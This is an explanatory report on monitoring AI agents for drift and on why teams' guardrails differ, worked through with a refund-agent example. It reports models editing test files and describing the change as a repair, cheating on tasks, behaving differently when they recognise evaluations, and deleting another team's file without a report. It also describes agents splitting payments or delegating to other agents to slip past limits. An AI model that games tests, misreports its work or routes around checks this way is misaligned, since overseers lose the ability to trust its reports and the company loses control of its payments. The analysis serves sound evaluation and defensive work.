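Here x is a case, and g_t(x) is the kind of outcome version t produces for it, such as a refund, a refusal or an escalation to an employee. If 14 of 200 replay cases end differently after an update, D is 7%. D also counts changes that cancel out in a comparison of totals. If seven of those 14 customers lose a refund and the other seven gain one, the refund rate stays the same, but D is still 7%.

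A high D isn't necessarily bad, since an update may correct mistakes. Abbas and colleagues use D to find cases that somebody should inspect. They also note that it misses changes within one kind of outcome. If an agent refunds £180 in March and £120 in September for the same broken machine, both outcomes count as refunds, so a company also needs to score whether the answers are correct.

The formula treats an agent's outcome as fixed, but real agents vary from run to run. Suppose an agent refunds a certain claim with probability p before an update and q afterwards. With one run of each version, the expected value of D is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

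| Refund probability before | After | Expected D |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 80% | 60% | 44% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

An unchanged agent therefore has a D of 32% on this claim, and an agent that changes to granting every refund has a lower one. To correct for this, the shop can run each version twice and measure how often its two decisions differ. Subtracting the average of the two versions' rates from D leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the probabilities are equal. Both changes in the table give 4%. Squaring makes small changes look tiny, so the shop should also compare the refund rates directly.

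The direction of the changes can also help show whether the agent is acting differently. Suppose 12 of the 14 changed cases went from escalation to refund and 2 went the other way. If the agent hadn't changed, random variation would be equally likely to move a case in either direction. A split at least this uneven would then happen only about 1.3% of the time, the same as the chance of getting at least 12 heads or at least 12 tails in 14 coin tosses. This test needs only one run of each version per case, and it works because both versions faced the same cases.

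In live traffic, the same cases don't recur, so the company has to compare rates. Four rates are easy to get from traces, but each can change for reasons other than drift.

| Measure | Example at the shop | Another possible reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Share of refunds for which the agent looked up the order first | The lookup tool was out of service |
| Escalation | Share of claims the agent passed to an employee | Customers bought more expensive goods |
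| Refusal | Share of claims the agent turned down | More claims came after the deadline |
| Human correction | Share of proposals that an employee changed or rejected | Employees stopped reading closely |

A change in which tools the agent uses is often the earliest sign. An agent that stops looking up orders may still reach the right answer most of the time, because most customers are honest, so its success rate will hardly fall at first. The rate at which people correct the agent is the hardest sign to interpret, because it can also fall when reviewers stop paying attention. The company may need to plant errors to check whether reviewers still catch them.

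### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the shop finds that the agent breaks a refund rule in 2% of cases and wants to know if the rate rises. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of cases it needs from each period is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new violation rates. The constant 7.85 follows from the two percentages the shop chose. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487 and the denominator is 0.01² = 0.0001, so n is about 3,800. For a rise from 2% to 10%, n is only about 135.

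The second figure is rougher, because 135 cases at a 2% rate contain fewer than three violations on average, but the gap between the two figures is still large. If the shop grades 50 cases a day, it can detect a fivefold rise in about three days but needs eleven weeks to detect a rise of one percentage point. Over those eleven weeks, an agent that handles 1,000 claims a day will commit about 760 extra violations.

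Running 380 cases ten times each gives a more precise result for those cases, but unlike grading 3,800 different cases, it adds no information about other customers' claims. A company that can't collect thousands of cases can still directly test the rules that are most dangerous to break. If the replay set contains 100 requests for refunds above the cap and the agent has always escalated every one, even two or three direct payments are worth investigating.

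### When the cases change instead of the agent

A change in the case mix can look like drift, even in a large sample. Suppose the agent approves 95% of simple claims and 40% of the rest. If simple claims grow from 80% to 90% of traffic, its overall approval rate rises from 84% to 89.5% without any drift. In a sample of a few thousand cases, that difference would be highly statistically significant, so a test of the overall rate alone would raise a false alarm.

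To correct for this, the shop can calculate the approval rate for each kind of claim and combine the new rates in the old proportions. Here that gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, the same as before. The method depends on sorting claims by facts the agent doesn't control, such as the price, the delivery date and whether the customer sent a photograph. If the agent labels claims as simple or disputed, a change in how it labels them could hide drift or be mistaken for it.

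The correction also works only for differences that the shop has recorded. If fraudsters learn to send convincing photographs, claims in the same category will become harder to judge, and the approval rate may change even though the agent hasn't. The shop can check this by running the replay set, whose cases contain no new fraud. If the replay results haven't changed, the customers probably have, although the cause could also be the agent's current memory if the replay set uses a frozen copy.

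### Too many alarms

Monitoring many agents can also produce many false alarms. A company with 50 agents that runs 20 checks on each every day makes 1,000 checks a day. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company should expect 50 false alarms a day even if no agent has changed. After several days of investigating harmless alarms, employees are unlikely to read new ones carefully.

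The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, so that each check raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.00005. The chance of any false alarm in a day is then at most 5%. But the shop would need about 11,700 cases per period, instead of 3,800, to detect the rise from 2% to 3%.

A cheaper option is to raise an alarm only when the same check fails two days in a row. If the results on each day are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, or about two or three false alarms a day. The results aren't quite independent when the checks all use one baseline, and the same caution applies if the company uses e-values to combine evidence from many days.

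Many companies could also run fewer checks. Testing the average reply length of all 50 agents every day takes attention away from more important tests, such as those for unauthorised payments. The shop could check for a few serious violations every day with a strict threshold, and review tone and length once a month.

### When the grader changes

Few companies can pay people to read 3,800 traces per period, so they often have a language model grade them. The quality of the grading depends on the model's instructions. Zhang gave Claude Fable an informal description of each kind of misconduct and annotated transcripts, and had it draft a rubric that people reviewed and rewrote. The finished rubric contains a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. For each session, the grader records whether the misconduct is present, whether the decision was a close call and whether the case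 is severe.

A grader is a supplier's model with a prompt, so it can drift for the same reasons as the agent. Suppose that 2% of the agent's runs break a rule, and that the grader catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the sound runs. It will report a violation rate of 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.8%. If an update makes the grader wrongly flag 2% of sound runs, the reported rate rises to 3.8%. The shop will see an increase of about one percentage point, although its agent hasn't changed. There seem to be no published measurements of how often this happens.

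A fixed set of cases that people have labelled can separate the two. Before each comparison, the grader marks the same old traces again. The traces and labels haven't changed, so any difference beyond the grader's usual run-to-run variation must come from the grader. The shop can also use the labels to correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of violations the grader catches and f is the share of sound runs it wrongly flags. With the updated grader, this gives (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02, the correct 2%.

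The labelled set has to be fairly large for this correction to be precise. With 300 sound traces, false-flag rates of 1% and 2% differ by only three wrong flags. The company can still read every verdict that changed. It should also keep the labelled cases out of the grader's prompt, since including them would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

A simpler safeguard is to keep the March traces and have one grader mark both the March and September runs on the same day. A stricter grader will then be stricter on both periods. This removes most of the problem, but the grader may still be better at recognising violations in one agent's writing style than in another's.

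People's standards can shift as well. A supervisor who has seen a wave of fraud may start to label borderline refunds as violations. A company can check for this by asking reviewers to relabel a few old cases without showing them the earlier labels.

### When the agent recognises a test

A replay set is informative only if the agent treats test cases like real ones. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar real situations. The agents were working on long tasks and had to react to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use.

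The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. The shop's agent might likewise mistake a replay case about a £205 refund for a test of quick service, and pay the refund.

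A constant gap between the agent's behaviour in tests and in real use would do little harm to a comparison over time. If the agent breaks a rule 3 percentage points more often in tests than in real use, both in March and in September, the tests still measure the change between the months correctly. But the comparison could mislead if an update changes how the agent responds to tests. The replay results could then change while customers notice nothing, or stay the same while the agent treats customers worse.

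Newer models may well differ in this respect. The commentary *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's automated audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked an internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These audits differ greatly from refund requests, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A deployer that moved from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.2 would therefore have no published basis for correcting its replay results.

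A replay set built from old traces, with plausible names and untidy order histories, gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than a list of invented puzzles does. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and a company can test its own evaluation against live traffic. For instance, the shop could compare how often the agent escalates disputed claims of £150 to £250 in the replay set and in a live sample. If the rates were close before an upgrade and are far apart after it, with the same mix of claims, the replay set is no longer a good guide to how the agent treats customers, and the shop needs a new one.

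## Why do teams in one company build different guardrails?

Teams often build different guardrails because the company gives them a general rule and leaves the details to them. Suppose the online shop's management announces that agents must not make large payments without human oversight. Three teams respond differently, and each believes it is following the rule. The web team takes "large" to mean above £200 and enforces that limit in code. The telephone-support team adds a line to its system prompt telling the agent to be careful with big refunds. The team that serves business customers buys a finished agent and keeps the supplier's default limit of £500.

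Independent research on why teams build different guardrails comes mostly from studies of "responsible AI", the work companies do to keep their AI systems fair, safe, private and accountable. Most of these studies were done before agents were common and looked at systems that predict or recommend. The causes they found probably apply to agents too, since deadlines and budgets affect a team in much the same way whatever kind of AI it builds. But none of the studies compared how different teams' agents enforce the same rule.

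### General principles and optional tools

The study closest to this question is *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which examines a multinational with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. In a project that began in June 2024, the researchers interviewed legal, technical and product staff, collected written answers and reviewed documents. The paper doesn't name the company, but five of its nine authors work for LVMH, the luxury-goods group, and the other four work for Stanford University.

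The group had a charter of principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. The charter applied to every unit, but each unit had to work out how to comply, and in 2024 the group was still developing a central way to check compliance. Some units built fairness measures into their tests, while others tested only performance. The quality of documentation depended on a team's expertise and resources, and on how risky the team thought its system was. The charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit championed it.

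Central staff also offered tools, such as ones for testing fairness or explaining a model's outputs. Teams had trouble connecting these tools with the charter, and often got no clear answer about which measures mattered for their system. A shared tool does little for consistency if each team decides whether and how to use it. The shop could publish a well-made payment check and still end up with three different limits, because no one has told the teams which refunds must go through it.

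This is good evidence that such variation occurs in a decentralised company, but it can't show how common the variation is. The paper doesn't report how many units took each approach, and the researchers had no access to the systems or their code. The company chose which systems to assess, and the study left out software from outside suppliers. The examples include systems that recommend products or forecast sales, but no agents.

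*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and finds similar difficulties across many companies. More than 100 of the studies reported that policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract for real development work, and more than 120 reported that people lacked the knowledge or training to do the work well. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

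Practice has improved since about 2023, as more companies have dedicated staff and some have replaced voluntary principles with required checklists and internal audits. Deng and colleagues still list inconsistent documentation standards between teams as a problem, but they cite only two studies for it. Many studies examine why teams struggle, but very few compare teams with each other.

The number of studies that mention a problem also doesn't show how many companies have it. Most of the 161 studies used interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. Most looked at predictive systems, so the review largely predates agents. Five of its nine authors work for Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

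### Separate platforms and budgets

In the group that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, each unit had its own data systems and development pipeline and made its own decisions about AI. In a group like this, a guardrail written for one unit's platform may not run on another's. For example, the web team's harness may be able to pause before the agent calls the refund tool, while the telephone team's product offers only a text box for instructions. The telephone team can't install the web team's check, so it writes the same refund limit into the prompt.

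Budgets also lead teams to build different guardrails. Deng and colleagues found that people who work on responsible AI often have to fit into schedules and budgets that product teams set, which leaves time only for shallow tests. Start-ups had more trouble than large technology companies, which can afford specialists. A small business unit with its own budget is probably in a similar position to a start-up. It can add a sentence to a prompt in a minute, but a coded check needs an engineer to write it, test it and update it when the payment system changes.

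### Unclear ownership and deadlines

A team may also do nothing because it assumes that another team is enforcing the rule. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. Some interviewees, usually at larger organisations, had taken no action because they believed another team was handling it. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". The shop's refund agents would go unchecked, for example, if the web team and the security department each expected the other to check them.

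In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The most common precaution, taken by 47%, was protecting private data, which one person can do alone. Only 14% had run adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. About 20% had taken none of the listed precautions.

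Company policy seemed to matter a great deal. Smith and colleagues found that the odds of adversarial testing were 14.44 times as high at companies with a policy on generative AI. They report this as some practices being up to fourteen times more likely under favourable conditions, but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people without a policy ran such tests, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43% of people with one did, which is less than nine times the share. We also can't tell from the survey whether policies caused the testing, since a company that takes safety seriously may well do both.

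The respondents worked at different companies, so the survey is only indirect evidence about teams within one company. It would apply to two of the shop's teams if, for example, one team's manager insisted on testing and the other's didn't. Only about half of the respondents described themselves as product managers. The study counted agents as generative AI tools but didn't report on them separately.

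*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better view of people working under the same rules because it covers a single technology organisation. Between April and November 2023, the researchers observed three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions, about 22 hours in all. They also interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists from different project teams.

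The governance team had written templates, workflows and training material, and it coached the project teams. One data scientist filled in a template's section on data sources, which helped with the task at hand, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the risk assessment templates only if the organisation required it. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. At the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing, and client deadlines took priority.

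These people had the same templates and the same help, so a lack of central guidance can't fully explain the differences. Deadlines probably explain a good part of them. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other development work.

Nahar and colleagues studied only one organisation and weren't allowed to record the meetings, so their account relies on a few people and the researchers' notes. The study also predates the spread of agents, and the guardrails it covered were mostly paperwork. A refund check written in code is harder to fake than paperwork because a team can't fill it in afterwards, but someone still has to write it under the same deadlines.

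### Agents that teams buy or build without engineers

A team that buys a finished agent also gets the supplier's choices, such as which actions need approval and what the default limits are. Employees who aren't engineers can set up an agent from a menu without learning that the company has a rule about payments. There is little independent research on either case. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues left out bought software, and most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had built their agents in-house.

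Most of the figures come from surveys that vendors paid for. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the previous year, 82% of the organisations had discovered agents they didn't know they had. They turned up most often in internal automation or scripts (51%) and on language model platforms, for example as custom assistants (47%), while 40% of respondents named business software with built-in automation. Security staff can't apply a company-wide guardrail to an agent they don't know exists.

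Colleagues' habits may also matter more than company rules. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. Okta sells software that controls access to company systems. Asked about reasons for using unapproved AI tools, 78% of workers said their team already used the tool and considered it normal, and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. The question covered chatbots as well as agents.

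Teams can end up with different limits without choosing any. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on another Cloud Security Alliance survey from January 2026, with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. When asked how their organisation determines an agent's access, 23% said it depends on the permissions of the person making the request. If a clerk at the shop can refund £100 and a manager £1,000, two copies of the same agent will then have different limits depending on who uses them. Only 18% said access depends on the agent's own permissions.

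### What the governance surveys measured

Discussions of agent governance often cite two other surveys. Deloitte (2026), which sells consulting services, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, all 202 worked at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were using or evaluating agents.

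| Survey | Question, paraphrased | Result | Does it compare teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Does the company have a mature model for governing agents? | 21% yes | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Does the company have clear guardrails that define agents' boundaries? | 66% yes | No |
| Okta | Does the company treat agents and bots with the same rigour as human staff? | 34% always | No, it compares agents with people |
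| EMA, for Cequence | Are you confident that your agents don't have more access than they need? | 94% very or somewhat confident | No |
| EMA, for Cequence | How do you give agents access? | 33% grant only what the task needs | No |
| Baron, for Aembit | Do different teams describe agents in inconsistent ways? | 63% agree | Yes, but only their descriptions |
| Baron, for Aembit | How consistently do you apply your access rules to agents? | 22% very consistently | Not directly |

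SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) presents the EMA figures of 94% and 33% as a gap between what companies believe and what they have verified. But the 33% is the share who said their agents get only the access their task requires, which doesn't measure verification. Another 38% give agents broader access and review it periodically, so some of them may have verified it too.

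The 94% also combines 48.5% who were very confident with 45.5% who were only somewhat confident. At least 61% of respondents must have been confident without limiting access to what the task required (94 − 33), but that minimum drops to about 16% if only the very confident are counted (48.5 − 32.7). The survey suggests overconfidence, but less clearly than the headline does. Its closest evidence of inconsistency is that almost 9% said they had no consistent process for granting access.

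In Okta's survey, 34% of executives said their company always applies the same controls to agents as to employees. Okta concludes that nearly two-thirds of organisations apply weaker controls to agents. However, that remainder would include companies that usually apply the same controls, and might include some that restrict agents more tightly than employees.

Deloitte prints the survey question beneath its charts but doesn't give the question behind the 21% figure. Its article about the same survey gives clear boundaries for agents, real-time monitoring and audit trails as examples of mature governance. A company could lack all of these and still have consistent guardrails, for instance if every team bought the same agent and left its settings unchanged. Still, a lack of central control makes inconsistency more likely and harder to notice.

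Only the Aembit survey had a question about differences between teams, and it covered how they describe agents. Different descriptions can lead to different guardrails, for example if one team calls its system an "assistant" and decides that the rules for agents don't apply. Asked how consistently their organisation applied access rules, 22% of respondents said very, 32% mostly, 18% somewhat and 14% not at all, while 14% were unsure. Baron interprets this as uneven application across teams and environments, but a single careless team could produce the same answers. A security specialist also may not know how the customer-service department has set up its agent.

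In the Aembit survey, 77% of respondents named security, engineering, IT or identity staff as the main owner of AI agent access, and only 9% said there was no clear owner. Ownership varies from company to company, but most respondents could name an owner at their own. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* misreads this result when it answers the question in its title with "At most companies, nobody knows". It also doesn't mention that Aembit paid for the survey.

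### When teams should differ

Some differences between guardrails are sensible because teams face different risks. Suppose an employee's check of a refund costs the shop £6 and catches every undeserved claim. If a share p of refunds is undeserved, checking a refund of £A saves p × £A on average, so the check is worthwhile when £A is more than £6 / p. The telephone team might see the most undeserved claims, because callers can't send photographs.

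| Team | Undeserved refunds | Amount above which a check pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 3% | £200 |
| Business customers | 0.5% | £1,200 |
| Telephone | 10% | £60 |

A company-wide limit of £200 would suit only the web team. It would delay business customers' refunds for little benefit, and let the telephone agent pay out many refunds that an employee should check. The average of the three amounts, about £490, would suit none of the teams.

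Teams also build different guardrails because they work in different countries and industries. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues note that expectations about consent and disclosure vary between countries, so agents in two countries may have to tell customers different things. Deng and colleagues found that concerns depend on the industry. Healthcare teams worry about clinical risk, lenders have to follow fair-lending law, and news organisations have to protect their editorial integrity. A company that owns both a clinic and a lender can't sensibly give their agents the same guardrails.

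The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) argues that applying the same controls to every agent restricts simple agents too much and slows delivery. It recommends matching controls to how independently an agent can act and what it can access. Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. This forecast is not evidence that uniform controls have caused failures.

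Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found, however, that local freedom can lead to uneven safeguards and leave the group with a poor view of its total risk. They favour minimum standards for everyone with room for local adaptation, and note that existing frameworks rarely address how much variation is acceptable.

Whatever the amount, a company can tell justified differences from accidental ones by checking whether someone recorded the reason for the difference and accepted the risk. The business team's £1,200 limit would count as justified if its record gave the 0.5% figure and named a finance director who had accepted the expected losses. The telephone team's vague line in the prompt would count as accidental if nobody could explain why it had no fixed limit, even if the agent had never made a bad payment. The definition of drift also depends on whether somebody approved the change.

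A team has to record its reasons when it makes the decision. Otherwise it can invent them when an auditor asks, much as one team in the study by Nahar and colleagues filled in its templates afterwards. The person who accepts the risk should also be accountable for the losses. For example, a telephone-support manager with targets for short calls has a reason to accept a high refund limit.

A recorded reason can be bad from the start or go out of date. If undeserved refunds rise from 0.5% to 2% of refunds to business customers, the amount above which a check pays for itself falls from £1,200 to £300. The finance director then has to decide again, because the losses are higher than those the director accepted.

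## What happens when guardrails for the same rule differ?

Guardrails for the same rule can produce the same result in every ordinary case but opposite results in an unusual one. Suppose the online shop replaces its vague rule about large payments with an exact one, that an employee must approve any refund above £200. The telephone team writes this rule into its agent's prompt. The web team uses software to compare each payment with £200. The business team uses software to compare the total each customer has received that day with £200.

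A customer then claims £450 for three broken coffee grinders. The order lists them separately, so the agent proposes three refunds of £150.

| Team | Guardrail | One refund of £450 | Three refunds of £150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Line in the prompt | Probably goes to an employee | Uncertain |
| Web | Coded check on each payment | Goes to an employee | The agent pays all three |
| Business | Coded check on the customer's daily total | Goes to an employee | The agent pays one, and the second goes to an employee |

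The web team's check compares each £150 payment with the £200 limit and allows all three. The business team's check stops the second payment because it would bring the day's total to £300. The telephone agent may or may not link the payments, and the result may differ in the next run.

If the head of security asks whether each team has a guardrail for refunds above £200, all three teams can truthfully say yes and demonstrate it with a single refund of £450.

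The business team's check also has faults. It delays a customer who is owed two unrelated refunds of £150 on the same day, and it allows a £450 claim if the agent spreads the payments over three days.

### Why the checks disagree

The rule doesn't define a refund. The web team took it to mean one payment, and the business team took it to mean a day's payments to one customer. A model given the rule in a prompt has to interpret it too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several models the social network Bluesky's written moderation policy. The models usually reached the same decision, but when they disagreed, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlation between how often the two models cited each rule was 0.87 when their decisions agreed and 0.48 when they didn't. Changing the level of detail in the instructions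 left 95% to 96% of each model's decisions the same, so adding detail to an ambiguous rule may not help much.

Guardrails can also disagree because they have different information. The web team's software receives one amount at a time, so it can't distinguish a third of a £450 claim from an ordinary £150 one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that most policy software is designed to work this way. The business team's software has more information, but its total is only as complete as its records, so a customer with two accounts has two separate totals.

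Two teams could also get very different protection from the same classifier if they set different thresholds. A classifier gives each message a score, and the harness acts on scores above the threshold. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested one classifier, Aegis-Guard-D, at two thresholds. On one set of specialised requests, the classifier caught 31.4% of the harmful ones when the threshold allowed 1% false positives, and 77.1% when it allowed 5%.

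Where a check runs determines what it can prevent. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system for IBM's open-source agent CUGA in which a rule can act at five points. The table applies these points to refunds.

| Position | What a refund rule can do there |
|---|---|
| Customer's request | Stop a request that mentions £450, but probably not one for "my money back" |
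| System prompt | Tell the model to add related refunds together |
| Tool description | Remind the model of the limit when it considers the refund tool |
| Between the proposed action and the payment | Hold the payment until an employee approves it |
| Final reply | Change what the customer reads after the money has moved |

In IBM's demonstration, the check on requests blocks an instruction to delete every customer contact. A reworded destructive request gets past this check, but the approval step stops the action. Teams can configure that step to approve actions automatically, so two teams can have the same approval rule while only one has a person who reads the requests. Shlomov and colleagues warn that independently built guardrails may give inconsistent outcomes, but don't measure how often this happens.

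Checks can also behave differently when something breaks. If the payment database goes down, the business team's software can't calculate a daily total. The software can refuse all refunds until the database returns, which engineers call failing closed, or let them through, which is failing open. Tallam favours failing closed. A manager with a long queue of angry customers might prefer failing open, and nobody could tell the two settings apart until the database failed.

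Finally, teams may run different versions of the same guardrail. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several generations of Meta's Llama Guard on the same harmless legal cases. Llama Guard 1 flagged none of them, Llama Guard 2 flagged 90%, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 60%, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 63%. Llama Guard 1's result isn't necessarily good, because a filter that never flags anything would also score zero. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found smaller differences between OpenAI's models. On material that its researchers thought needed little or no moderation, GPT-4.1 refused to answer 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%. OpenAI's separate moderation service flagged 2.4% of responses.

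### Guardrail classifiers on the same cases

Several studies have run competing classifiers on the same cases. Most of these classifiers look for dangerous or abusive text, so their error rates apply to a filter that a refund agent might use against manipulative messages, but not to a payment limit. A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses.

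| Study | Guardrail | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety-Flag* | ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| *Safety-Flag* | Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| *Safety-Flag* | WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| *Safety-Flag* | Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| *GuardrailAgent* | Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% | 46.0% |
| *GuardrailAgent* | OpenAI Moderation | 2.2% | 50.8% |
| *StepShield* | Language model as judge | 5.6% | 4.6% |
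| *StepShield* | Fixed text patterns | 78% | 14% |

The studies used different cases, so only rows from the same study are comparable. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guardrails on about 1,200 items, half of them harmful, from six public test sets. WildGuard caught 89% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma caught half, but WildGuard also wrongly flagged more than three times as many harmless items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, which explains some of its misses. WildGuard's training data overlapped with one of the test sets, so its result may be inflated.

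A classifier's tendency on one set of cases may not carry over to another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models on the prompts, reasoning and answers of models that reason before they reply. The ShieldGemma models had the opposite fault in this comparison, catching most of the harmful items but raising many false alarms.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026), which mainly presents a competing defence, tested the two classifiers in the table on real attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Llama Guard 4 caught 54.0% of the attempts and OpenAI's service caught 49.2%. These rates don't show whether the two caught the same attempts, so they could have disagreed on as few as 4.8% of them or as many as 96.8%. A company therefore can't use its guardrails' separate error rates to work out how consistent they are with each other.

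*StepShield* (2026) is the closest of these studies to enterprise agents, because its detectors examined records of agents' actions. Rogue behaviour occurred in 8.1% of its test runs. About 60% of the judge's alerts were correct, compared with 9% for the fixed patterns. The paper calls 8.1% realistic, but many companies would hope for a much lower rate. If 1% of the shop's runs went wrong and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 15% of its alerts would be correct. A team with few violations might therefore switch off a guardrail that another team finds useful.

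### The same guardrail on different models

The shop could give every team the telephone team's prompt, but the agents might still behave differently if they ran on different models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same instructions not to cheat on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the strictest wording, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall. But eight models still cheated, and instructions against cheating made four models cheat more.

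*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested several models on coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, with instructions not to edit the tests. The models split into two groups by how often they cheated. A Qwen model edited the test file in 18 runs and described the change as a repair.

Two versions of one model can respond differently to the same sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested agents on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the sentence, cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The post covers a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

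Models also differ widely in how often they take improper shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
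| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and filed no report. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

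None of these scenarios tested a refund limit, so the scores don't predict how often the shop's agents would overpay. But they suggest why a coded check can give uneven results across models. The web team's software would stop a single £450 refund whichever model the agent used, but it wouldn't stop the agent from splitting the claim into smaller refunds. If an agent on one model split 1% of large claims and an agent on another split 20%, the check would let through twenty times as many unapproved claims on the second model.

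A policy layer can improve every model's performance and still leave gaps between models. Shlomov and colleagues tested IBM's system on 26 back-office tasks. The system raised the share of correctly completed tasks from 49.2% to 82.3% with GPT-OSS-120B, from 50.0% to 68.5% with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.5% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1. IBM was testing its own product, and the score measures task completion, which isn't the same as following a rule.

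### When one agent hands work to another

Differences between guardrails matter more when agents can delegate. Suppose the business team's check stops the second £150 refund and the agent, still trying to settle the claim, asks the web team's agent to refund the other two grinders. The web team's check allows both £150 payments, so the customer receives £450 without any employee's approval. Neither team has a record of a broken rule, because the business team's trace shows a stopped payment and a handover, and the web team's trace shows two payments within its limit.

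Broader permissions in one agent can also let another bypass its own limits. If the web agent can change delivery addresses and the business agent can't, the business agent can get an address changed by asking the web agent to do it. Computer scientists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of a less privileged one. Tallam notes that access-control software typically checks only the most recent caller. Here that is the web agent, so the software would allow the change.

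Tallam proposes that authority should only ever shrink as work passes along a chain. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the permissions of each person or agent in the chain, the last agent may use only those that all of them share:

allowed permissions = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

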